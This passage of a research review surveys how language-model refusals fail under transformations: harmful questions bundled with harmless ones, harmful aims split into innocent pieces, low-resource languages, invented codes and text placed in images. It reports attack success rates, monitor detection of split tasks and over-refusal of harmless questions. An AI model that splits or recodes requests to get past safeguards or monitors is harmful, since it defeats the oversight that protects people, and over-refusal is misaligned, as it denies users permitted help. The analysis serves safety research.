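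The model also doesn't appear to overlook the harmful question. Its attention to that question was higher in bundles that got a harmful answer than in those that didn't, whereas in *LongGuard* the filters' attention to harmful passages fell as inputs grew. Letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering lowered its rate of harmful answers from 82% to 65%. In one remaining failure the paper reproduces, the model's reasoning identified the harm and raised the option of refusing, but the model still answered.

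Training may reward this behaviour. Kim and colleagues used four open *reward models*, programs that grade answers during training, to score three responses to a bundle: refusing everything, refusing only the harmful question, and answering everything. As the number of harmless questions grew, both safe responses lost much of their advantage, and answering everything eventually scored higher than refusing everything. That would make sense if each useful answer raises the score, so that many useful answers outweigh one harmful one.

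The researchers then trained Llama 3.1-8B and Phi-4 on 500 bundles to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones, which brought the attack success rate below 1%. Training on good responses alone lowered Llama's rate only from 41% to 24%.

Existing filters are a poor substitute for this training. Llama Guard 4, Meta's filter, flagged 92% of the harmful questions when they were presented alone and 27% when they were in bundles of nine. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 69% alone and 43% in bundles.

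### Refusing the harmless part

Refusing a whole bundle because one question in it is harmful also violates the requirement. Kim and colleagues describe this response but don't report how often models gave it. Their retrained models still solved mathematics problems about as well in bundles with no harmful question, so the training didn't teach them to refuse every bundle. It is unclear whether the retrained models answer the harmless questions when a harmful one is present.

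More direct evidence comes from systems that look up documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested harmless questions combined with three, five or seven documents, some of them harmful. Llama 3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful documents rose, and it refused chemistry questions most. Strict invariance is easy to defend here because a search system chose the documents and they reveal nothing about the user.

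Some of these refusals may have been correct for another reason. The prompt told the models to answer only from the documents provided. If those were all harmful texts that didn't address the question, a model that said it couldn't answer was following instructions, but the judge may have counted its reply as a refusal.

Maskey and colleagues then shifted Llama's activations towards those of prompts it had answered, which cut over-refusal to 4.3%. Their results include no matching figure for harmful questions, so the shift may also have made the model more willing to answer those.

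### A harmful aim spread over several parts

A harmful question bundled with harmless material is still present in the prompt. But a user can also divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, such as asking where a certain person parks, when she leaves work and which entrance has no camera. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally defines this case as requests q₁ to qₖ that together accomplish a harmful aim *h*, although no single request does.

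To detect a harmful request split into *k* questions that are each harmless alone, the judge has to assess the questions together. Invariance for each question doesn't help, because the model should answer each one if a stranger asks it alone. Combining the separate verdicts doesn't help either. A rule that uses only the verdicts receives "harmless" *k* times whether or not the questions share a harmful aim, so it must get one of the two cases wrong.

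Fu and colleagues tested whether models do this within a single prompt. They gave 15 models four versions of each of 100 harmful requests. One version stated the request outright, and the others split it into two, three or four pieces. The four-piece version also left the model to infer a connecting idea. Every prompt ended with the same neutral instruction to combine the information. The researchers tested the prompts without filler and also with the pieces scattered through old books, for totals of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

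A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 against the original request, and the researchers counted anything below 5 as safe. "Safe" therefore includes some answers that contained prohibited material but didn't fully carry out the request. The table gives the percentage of safe answers for eight of the 15 models and the average for all 15. The last two columns average the three versions in which the model had to infer the aim.

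| Model | Stated outright, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no filler | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100 | 44 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 81 | 52 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 99 | 89 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 24 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 35 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 | 27 | 6 |
| Average of all 15 | 95 | 56 | 42 |

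At 64,000 tokens, the average was 45% for two pieces, 41% for three and 40% for four. The gap between stated and inferred aims was 53 percentage points at 64,000 tokens, but most of it was present without filler, when it was 44 points. A few models, such as Qwen3-Next, became safer in long prompts. The gap was smaller on a second set of 100 requests, where GPT-oss-120b gave safe answers to 91% of the stated requests and about 69% of the divided ones at 64,000 tokens. All the models in the main test date from 2025 or earlier.

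### Missing the aim or missing the harm

As with padding, confusion could make a model look safer than it is. To check this, Fu and colleagues divided harmless requests in the same way and gave them to three of the models. The models worked out the aim in 95% to 100% of cases at every length. These figures are all multiples of five, which suggests only about 20 tests per condition, but the contrast with the harmful requests is large. At 64,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash worked out nearly all the harmless aims but gave safe answers to only 2% to 14% of the harmful requests.

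The researchers conclude that models are better at refusing explicit harmful requests than harmful aims they must infer. The models' written reasoning suggests that the harm judgment itself often fails. At 16,000 tokens and with little reasoning, GPT-oss-20b combined the pieces without recognising the harm in 73% of responses, gave a warning but helped anyway in 20%, and responded safely in only 7%. With the most reasoning, it missed the harm in 13%, warned but helped in 10%, and responded safely in 76%. Bundled questions seem to cause a different failure, since the model often recognises the harm but answers anyway.

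More reasoning also helped GPT-oss-120b. At 64,000 tokens, its share of safe answers rose from 12% with low reasoning effort to 40% with medium and 63% with high. Without filler, the share rose from 72% with low effort to 92% with high, with nearly all of the gain between low and medium.

The comparison between stated and inferred aims is imperfect because the two versions ask for different amounts of help. When the prompt states a request outright, the model has to supply the method, but the divided versions often include technical details already, so the model mostly assembles what the user has provided. OpenAI's argument about supplied text implies that assembly adds less danger, although the GAO tests suggest that it can be valuable. The pieces also weren't always harmless, since a separate judge found some sign of harm in at least one piece in 54% of the divided requests.

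A test of spacing avoids the first problem because it keeps the pieces the same and changes only the distance between them. Scattering pieces that had been next to each other weakened GPT-oss-120b's judgment, lowering its rate of safe answers from 86% to 68%. It barely affected GPT-oss-20b, whose rate fell from 74% to 72%.

### Judging the whole

A simple remedy is a system message that asks the model to consider whether the combined information could do harm. When Fu and colleagues added one, safe answers to divided requests rose from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also refused more harmless but sensitive questions (13.3%, up from 2.3%), while GPT-4.1 refused slightly fewer.

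Two existing safety-training methods caused a larger increase in over-refusal. One raised a small reasoning model's share of safe answers from 34% to 82%, but also raised its over-refusal on XSTest from under 2% to 41%. The other raised the share of safe answers to 55% and over-refusal to 36%.

Another option is a *monitor*, a filter that follows an agent's work as it happens. Pramod and colleagues simulated agents carrying out 582 harmful tasks, each split into 3 to 13 requests, sometimes with harmless requests in between. They allowed each monitor a false alarm rate of up to 10% on harmless conversations. A monitor that saw only the agent's latest message caught 78% of harmful conversations, while one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%.

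The first monitor did so well because real projects rarely divide into entirely harmless parts. Many of the agent's individual steps were harmful enough to flag. In one example, the agent drafts an email to steal passwords long before it sends the stolen data to the attacker.

Reading the whole conversation also led to early alarms. The whole-conversation monitor raised its first alarm between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task in only 17% of harmful cases, mostly because it had already raised the alarm at the user's message just before that commitment. Asking it to judge the agent's current action in light of the conversation raised that share to 43%, and it still caught 94% of the harmful conversations. With most of the models used as monitors, monitors of this kind also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful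 step.

A monitor can judge only the requests it sees, and a user can split a forbidden request into permitted pieces and send each one in a separate conversation or to a different model. Glukhov and colleagues call these pieces *mosaic prompts*. A user who knows how the pieces fit together can combine the answers into the forbidden one without the model. To prevent this, a monitor would have to link requests across conversations or refuse pieces that almost everyone else would use harmlessly.

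## Translation and artificial codes

A faithful translation should not change a model's harm judgment, but in 2023 it often did. Slator's *Large Language Model Translation Safety* reports that Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University translated harmful English requests with Google Translate and gave them to GPT-4 in 12 languages. Some were *low-resource languages*, which have little text for a model to learn from. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that translating requests into these languages raised the rate at which they got past the safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Rates were much lower in languages with more training text.

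In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap among users who weren't trying to bypass the model's safeguards. Prompts in low-resource languages produced harmful content about three times as often as prompts in high-resource ones. The usual explanation is that developers write most of their refusal examples in English, and that a model's general ability carries over to other languages better than its refusals do.

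### Models that fail most in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran the largest test of this explanation and got a mixed result. They used Deng and colleagues' MultiJail test set, which has 315 prompts in each of ten languages. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, producing 1.9 million responses.

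A raw failure rate doesn't show whether the model, the prompt or the language is at fault. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues borrowed *item response theory*, which exam designers use to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students and the prompts are the questions. There are four main parameters:

- θ is how reliably a model responds safely in general.
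- β is how hard a prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γ is how much harder a language makes every prompt.
- τ is how much harder one prompt is in one language than β and γ would predict.

In simplified form, the chance of a safe response is

Pr(safe) = σ(θ − β − γ − τ),

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50% and σ(2) ≈ 88%. Take a model with θ = 3 and a prompt with β = 1. In English, where γ and τ are zero by definition, the chance of a safe response is 88%. In a language with γ = 0.5 it is 82%, and if this particular prompt also has τ = 1.5 there, it is 50%. Most of the drop then comes from one prompt, so a developer should look at its translation before retraining the model on the whole language. (The full formula also lets each model be stronger or weaker in a given language, and lets some prompts separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply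 than others.)

The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because raising a language's γ by 1 and lowering all its τ values by 1 leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts whose difficulty seemed to vary little between languages and held τ close to zero for those.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Different settings of one model behave much alike, so it is fairer to count models, and 6 of 16 failed most often in English. Grok's failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's weakness in English is small, since it failed only about 3% of the time overall. GPT models followed the older pattern and often failed most in Swahili or Javanese.

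Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok looked safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the requests. They found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of its answers, and after they corrected for these, English was still 6 to 9 percentage points worse than every low-resource language. They also read 300 prompts and responses from configurations that were worst in English, and found detailed help in English but short refusals in the low-resource versions.

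The prompts are another possible cause, since MultiJail translates them from English and some may lose their force. The pattern also appeared on XSafety, a test set built differently, where 22 of 53 configurations were worst in English. But eight Grok configurations showed it only on MultiJail and eight GPT configurations only on XSafety, so which models show the pattern depends partly on the prompts. Nobody has yet explained why some models fail more in English.

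### Failures among requests handled safely in English

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result. Migone tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages, counting only requests that a model had handled safely in English. Depending on the model, an average of 21.9% to 44.4% of those requests got unsafe answers in translation. *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), from Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual evaluations, appears to describe the same study. It reports about 210,000 responses, which works out to roughly 270 prompts for each model and language.

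Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Imagine 100 requests, of which a model answers 40 unsafely in English and 25 unsafely in translation. Zhang and colleagues would record a model that is weaker in English. If failures in the two languages are unrelated, the counts look like this:

| | Safe in translation | Unsafe in translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 45 | 15 | 60 |
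| Unsafe in English | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Migone's measure uses only the first row, where 15 of 60 requests (25%) became unsafe, and excludes the 30 requests that became safe. It suits someone worried about misuse, because a user refused in English can try another language, but it doesn't show that the model is less safe in translation overall. Zhou and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same structure.

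Chance also raises the measure, because some requests handled safely in English would fail on a second English run. Evaluators should therefore compare the failure rate in translation with the failure rate when the same requests are rerun in English.

Welo Data's figures suggest that this two-way movement matters for some models. The rate of unsafe answers rose by 20 to 25 percentage points in the most affected models and by less than 6 in the least affected, whose rates were high everywhere. If these are Migone's ten models, even the least affected had a conditioned rate of at least 21.9%. If one of those least affected models had an unsafe rate of 40% in English, translation would have changed its answers from safe to unsafe for at least 13% of all requests and from unsafe to safe for at least 7%.

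Conditioning can't explain a net rise of 20 points, though, so the choice of languages probably matters as well. Zhang and colleagues' least-resourced languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, all of which have tens of millions of speakers. Migone's 78 include languages with far fewer resources, and the failures concentrate in certain language families. Welo Data found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60–90% higher in the Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. Even among the ten languages in MultiJail, Javanese (44%) and Swahili (34%) had the largest shares of prompts that were harder than predicted from their difficulty in English and the language's general effect. The shares in the other languages were 17–27%.

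Bad translation is harder to rule out. It can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, or obscure the words that would have triggered a refusal while leaving the aim clear. Native speakers who rated 945 of MultiJail's translations found problems in 11%; in one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although severe errors accounted for some of the most extreme values. Native speakers also examined 30 of the good translations that had extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution or a phrase that sounded less threatening in the other language.

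That is reassuring for ten fairly well-supported languages, but machine translation is worst for the kind of language Migone added. Migone reports that the ordering of language families is confounded with how badly the translations degenerate, while the differences between models remain under every control. The list of the most dangerous languages is therefore less certain than the finding that models differ in where they fail. Ranking the models by overall failure rate doesn't work either, because nine of the ten changed places when Migone switched between three estimates of the same quantity that condition on English safety in different ways.

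Some of the disagreement also reflects real differences between models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gave several open models the same harmful prompts in many languages. Llama-70B's attack success rate fell from 11.9% in English to 6.8% in Bengali and 1.7% in Czech, while OLMo-32B's rose from 4.1% in English to 15.6% in Bengali and 11.3% in Czech. Qwen-27B and gpt-oss stayed below 1% in all three languages. The same test set can therefore support either side of the disagreement, depending on which model is tested.

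### Neither refusing nor helping

The figures for Yoruba, spoken mainly in Nigeria, vary widely even for a single model. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of 572 harmful prompts in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the same model gave unsafe answers to no more than 8 of 75 Yoruba requests, or about 11%.

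The two studies used different prompts and translation software, but they also counted different things. Wang and colleagues counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, while the second study counted answers that a filter labelled unsafe. A model that only half understands a request may ramble on the topic without refusing or giving usable help. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that low measured harm in Yoruba often meant poor comprehension, and that Llama 3.1-8B refused none of the Yoruba prompts. The filter in the second study was also very small, so it may have missed harm written in Yoruba.

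This kind of protection lasts only until the model learns the language. The African study recommends reporting any refusal rate together with how often the model understood the prompt. It also shows that a model can understand prompts and stay safe, since Gemini 2.0 Flash combined high comprehension with low attack success in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* tested 75 requests in English and five other languages. It found no unsafe answers in English and 35 among the 375 answers in the other languages. That average of 9.3% is far below the 79% from 2023, but a user can try all five languages. Between 8 and 35 of the 75 requests got an unsafe answer in at least one of them, depending on how much the failures overlapped. The prompts were translated from English, and a native speaker might phrase a request quite differently. The paper cites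 evidence that English-centred filters get much worse when testers adapt prompts fully to African languages.

Changing the language can make a model refuse too few unsafe prompts or too many safe ones. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Llama 3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts in English but 69.5% in Turkish. Another model refused unsafe prompts about equally often in every language, but its over-refusal rate rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the 11 others. The one-sided form of invariance would miss this second problem, which affects only people with harmless questions.

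### Newer models and official tests

The strongest models of 2026 seem more consistent across languages than the models in most of these studies. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares models' safety scores on 670 English prompts with their scores across four languages, including English, with 670 prompts in each. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53, and DeepSeek R1 rose from 0.45 to 0.48. The second score includes the English prompts, so it understates the difference between English and the other three languages, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash must have averaged about 0.49. Perfect scores in these four languages give little information about how a model would do in Bashkir or Yoruba.

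Some developers publish safety results for their own models by language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model, includes a test with safety questions translated into 50 languages. Without the company's external filters, R1 earned 74.2% of the possible points, close to the 75.2% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An average over 50 languages can hide a few very weak ones, so DeepSeek also scored each language separately and classed any below 60 points as high-risk for that model.

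Governments have begun to test this together. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led an exercise with official bodies from seven other countries, among them Kenya and Japan, and from the European Union. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry body's brief on mass-casualty weapons and hacking, the partners translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, across five categories of harm. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, mainly to develop a common method and to compare automatic judges with human ones. The exercise is therefore more useful as a guide to testing than as evidence of how safe current models are.

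### One refusal direction for many languages

Wang and colleagues tested whether refusal works separately in each language, which would require developers to train it separately too. They used the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found in English. Erasing this direction made models comply with harmful requests in all the other languages where they normally refused. Directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance approaching or exceeding 90%. In Yoruba, where Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of requests, erasing the English direction raised that to 87%.

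The refusal mechanism seems to be shared across languages, but it doesn't respond equally in all of them. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions ran roughly parallel across languages, but that activations for harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated outside English. On this account, the model can refuse in Korean but gets a weaker signal that it should. This may be a failure of the harm judgment, but the measurements come from the end of the input, so the harm signal could be intact earlier in the prompt, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

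Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and reviewed the machine translations by hand. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

Belarusian, which is close to Russian, behaved much like English. Erasing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian to 99%, and adding it lowered compliance to 1%. In Bashkir and Tajik, adding the English direction lowered compliance only to 41% and 43%. Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect, even in the languages they came from.

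If the model accepts nearly every harmful prompt in Tajik, a comparison of harmful and harmless Tajik prompts contains hardly any refusals to detect. The Tajik direction therefore fails because the refusals are missing, and its failure doesn't explain why they are missing. The English direction is more informative, because adding it made the model refuse about half of the Tajik requests, which shows that the model can refuse in Tajik. But adding it also makes models refuse harmless requests, so it wouldn't be a good repair.

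### Models taught an invented code

Languages differ in vocabulary, culture and the amount of text models have been trained on. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, avoided these differences by inventing a rule that rewrites text into a form unlike any ordinary language. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the original exactly. The researchers decoded each answer before scoring it.

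The models first had to learn the code. GPT-4.1 mini originally scored zero on coded ability tests and gave no harmful answers in code, so it looked safe only because it couldn't use the code, just as a model that can't read Yoruba looks safe in Yoruba. Li and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 mini and four small open models on coded text, and taught Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet with examples in the prompt. They then tested each model in plain English and in code, using 100 harmful requests and 100 questions from each of three ability tests.

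Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers to 2.3% of the plain requests and 43.0% of the coded ones, while its ability scores changed by at most 7.3 percentage points. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 12.0%. It still did well on coded science and mathematics, but its general-knowledge score fell further, apparently because it held back on coded multiple-choice questions.

In the main retraining runs, 10% of the data were coded harmful examples, which partly taught the models to misbehave in code. Li and colleagues also retrained Llama 3-8B on harmless coded text alone. The table gives the results in percent.

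| Model and training data | Science, plain / coded | Mathematics, plain / coded | Harmful answers, plain / coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, 10% harmful | 89.0 / 90.0 | 83.0 / 88.0 | 13.3 / 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10% harmful | 75.0 / 68.3 | 75.0 / 4.7 | 3.7 / 67.0 |
| Llama 3-8B, 10% harmful | 57.3 / 72.3 | 63.3 / 64.3 | 3.7 / 67.7 |
| Llama 3-8B, harmless only | 69.7 / 72.7 | 67.0 / 64.3 | 1.7 / 40.3 |

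Training on harmless data alone raised the rate of harmful answers in code to 40.3%, while the rate in plain English stayed at 1.7%. When 20% of the training data was harmful, the rates rose to 79.7% in code and 5.3% in plain English. A tester who checked the retrained model only in plain English would have seen almost nothing wrong. OpenAI's safety checks on retraining didn't prevent the effect in GPT-4.1 mini.

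Retraining also lowered Llama's ability scores in plain English. It left Qwen almost unable to do mathematics in code, though Qwen still gave harmful answers to 67% of the coded requests. Harmful answers rose in every retrained model except Mistral 7B, which already gave them to 80% of the plain requests.

### Why ability spreads further than refusal

The simplest explanation of the harmless-only result is that Llama learned to use its knowledge in the code but not to refuse in it. That would fit how models are built, because they gain knowledge from an enormous variety of text but learn to refuse from a much narrower set of examples. Alternatively, the training may have taught Llama to comply with every coded message, since presumably nearly all the ones it saw got helpful replies. Training it on some coded refusals unrelated to harm, such as refusals of impossible tasks, could help tell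 these explanations apart. If harmful answers stayed common, the first would look stronger.

The results for Gemini and Claude only partly avoid this problem. Nobody retrained these models, but examples in a prompt can also weaken refusals, especially if the examples are harmful. In a related test on Gemini, 10% of the examples were harmful, and the same may be true of the main test.

That related test measured behaviour other than refusal. Gemini sided with a user's stated opinion against the reference answer in 52.0% of plain cases and 68.7% of coded ones. When a question gave too little information to decide, it chose the stereotyped answer in 2.0% of plain cases and 15.7% of coded ones. GPT-4.1 mini showed similar increases on both measures. These results suggest that an unfamiliar form of input weakens several habits developers try to train into a model, not just refusal. They also make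 it less likely that the code merely hid alarming words, since flattery and stereotyping don't depend on such words.

Li and colleagues also added random errors to the coded text to see whether ability and harmful answers would disappear together. With two kinds of error, both fell close to zero at the highest error level. With a third kind, Llama still gave harmful answers to 36% of requests when it could answer almost none of the ability questions. One unreadable number makes a mathematics problem unsolvable, but a few legible words may be enough to guess what a harmful request is about. Ability tests can therefore underestimate how much a model understands, so a low score in a language or code isn't good evidence that harmful requests will fail there.

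Refusal sometimes spreads at least as far as ability. Grok understood Bengali and refused more often in it than in English, and Llama-70B was safer in Czech. The invented code is a cleaner test than either language, but it is less natural, and the experiments don't show whether models decode the text internally or learn a shallower mapping. A model that decoded every request into something like plain English before judging it should have refused most of them.

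The code made models less cautious in these tests, although an unexplained code should, if anything, make them more cautious. A filter given the one rule in use can decode the text first, so the theorem Glukhov and colleagues proved about unlimited rewritings does not prevent a fix. But if a user has retrained the model on a private code, the rule may appear only in the training data.

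## Text moved into images and speech

A picture of a typed sentence is also a kind of code, but one that almost any reader can decode. The requirement takes its cleanest form here. The same words should get the same judgment whether the user types them, shows them in a picture or says them aloud:

R(x) = R(picture of x) = R(recording of x).

A request stays the same when it is moved from text into an image or speech, and the answer is just as useful. The medium is also weak evidence about the sender, because people send screenshots and talk to their phones for ordinary reasons.

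The words in a picture aren't always the user's own, though. Someone who photographs a threatening letter and asks what it says is only asking the model to read it. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) pairs pictures of harmful and harmless instructions with the same typed request to describe the image. A model that reads out a harmful instruction in this test does what the user asked without carrying out the instruction.

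The requirement also doesn't cover a picture and a text that are harmless apart but harmful together. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives the example of a bleach container shown with the question "Should I drink this?" The picture shows what "this" refers to, so the model should judge the pair differently from the text alone. The pair should be compared with the typed question "Should I drink bleach?" *MCBench* (2026) tests the ability to judge picture and text together and treats it as separate from refusing openly harmful requests.

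### How pictures and sound reach a language model

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes three parts that many models that accept images have in common. An encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a connector converts these into the kind of lists that the language model uses for words, and the language model processes the picture and text together. The language model has usually already been safety-trained on text. For MiniGPT-4, an early open model, the developers then trained only the connector. That can teach the system to describe what a picture shows without teaching it to refuse harmful requests that appear in the picture.

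Some voice assistants use three programs in sequence to transcribe speech, answer the transcript and read the answer aloud. The language model receives only text, so refusals learned on text apply directly. OpenAI contrasts this design with GPT-Live-1, its 2026 voice model, which handles incoming and outgoing audio itself. Such a model can respond to tone and pauses, but its refusals have to work on audio.

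When a harmful request is put into an image, the model's representation of it may be close enough to that of the typed request for the model to answer, but too far away to trigger a refusal. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) found that models whose image and text representations were further apart were more likely to respond unsafely to harmful prompts. The gap arose in pretraining and persisted through later training.

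*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that larger models won't remove this distance, because pictures and language carry different information and no linear conversion can fully align them. The paper allows for partial alignment and doesn't show that better alignment would reduce failures. Its argument also seems weaker for a picture of a sentence than for a photograph, because a picture of a sentence carries nearly the same information as the sentence.

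### The first tests of text in images

In 2023, Gong and colleagues put 500 harmful questions to six open models. The models gave prohibited answers to 44.8% of the typed questions, and to 82.5% when the researchers reworded the requests and moved part of the text into an image. This comparison changes both the wording and the medium, but a smaller test on 50 questions and three of the models separates the two. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

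| Form of the request | LLaVA-1.5 13B | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| Plain question, in an image | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| Reworded request, all typed | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Reworded request, partly in an image | 92 | 90 | 82 |

Two models gave fewer harmful answers when the plain question was moved into an image, and the third gave harmful answers to only four more of the 50 questions. The models either still refused or couldn't follow a question in that form. Using an image instead of typed text made a large difference only for the reworded request. CogVLM's low rates of harmful answers to typed text are also misleading, because it often misunderstood prompts without a picture.

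*MM-SafetyBench* (2023) reported similar increases. In LLaVA-1.5, putting text in images raised the attack success rate in all 13 categories, by an average of more than 30 percentage points in the smaller version and 28.3 in the larger. Generated pictures of the subject, without any text, had a weaker effect, raising the rate in 10 categories in the smaller version and 9 in the larger. The benchmark contains 1,680 questions. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) has since extended it to 12 languages.

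### Where the gap has closed

Some newer models refuse harmful requests about as often when the text is in an image as when it is typed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten open models on 472 harmful requests. They typed each request, then showed it as text in an image beside a neutral typed instruction. In other tests, they replaced the text in the image with a harmful picture, or kept the text and typed an unrelated harmless question beside it. The table gives refusal rates in percent. Refusals in the last column are mistakes.

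| Model | Request typed | Request as text in an image | Harmful picture | Harmless question beside harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 98.5 | 93.9 | 50.8 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.6 | 88.7 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 95.1 | 89.2 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 72.3 | 56.3 | 59.9 |
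| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.1 | 55.4 | 18.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 89.2 | 57.8 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 32.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B, reasoning | 79.2 | 61.7 | 10.4 | 11.7 |

When harmful requests were moved from typed text into images, refusal rates fell by no more than two points, if at all, for four models, by up to five points for three more, and by 12 to 18 points for the other three. Qwen3-VL-32B seems to have closed the gap partly by refusing whenever harmful text is visible, since it also refused more than half of the harmless questions. Qwen3.5-9B refused every harmful request in an image but only about a tenth of the harmless questions, so it was better at telling what the user wanted.

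Every model refused harmful pictures without text less often than the same aims written in an image, and the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-9B refused only about half of the pictures. This comparison isn't a strict test of invariance, though, because a picture of an activity is vaguer than a sentence asking for help with it.

A blank picture, like padding in text, should have no effect. Adding one to a typed harmful request changed the refusal rate by less than four points in seven of the models. It lowered the rate by 5.5 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 7.4 in GLM-4.1V, and raised it by 10 in Qwen3-VL-2B.

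Results for commercial models look worse. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, each as text alone and as text with an image. With the image, refusals fell from 83% to 57% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 69% to 47% for Gemini 3 Flash. Two judge models agreed that at least 97% of the harmful pairs had the same intent, so a change of meaning explains little of the drop. But some of the answers that replaced refusals may have been safe. Zhang and colleagues checked the content of unrefused answers only for four open models, and most of those answers addressed the harmful request at least partly.

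### Refusal that responds mainly to text

Li and colleagues searched their ten models for neurons (single numbers in the network's internal lists) that drive refusal. For typed requests, they found 48 to 130 per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Setting these to the values they have for harmless requests lowered refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. With harmful pictures, the same search found at most nine per model, and changing those had no consistent effect. A handful of directions captured the safety signal for text, but capturing it for pictures took at least 50. Text in an image seems to activate the text mechanism once the model has read it, which would explain why models handle it better than pictures.

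Zhang and colleagues tested whether refusal learned on text still works when a picture is present. They took the refusal direction from text prompts and shifted the activations for 50 harmless picture prompts in that direction. The four open models then refused 68% to 92% of the prompts. Equal shifts in the opposite or an unrelated direction produced refusals for at most 18%. Refusal can therefore operate on picture inputs, but harmful ones often don't trigger it. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful text prompts lay beyond the point where refusal normally begins, compared with 43% of the versions with pictures.

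Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety mechanism is intact and that picture inputs bypass it. Their evidence supports this well for refusal but less well for the harm judgment, because they measured activations at the end of the input, which mostly reflect refusal. The 43% may therefore be another measure of the low refusal rate rather than an explanation for it.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) also found that refusal directions from text transfer to other media, but unevenly across models and layers. Using these directions made models refuse safe inputs, and correcting for the average difference between text and other inputs reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. These results are compatible with the claim that pictures and language can't be fully aligned, because one direction can transfer even if most of the space doesn't match.

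### Scoring consistency across 24 forms

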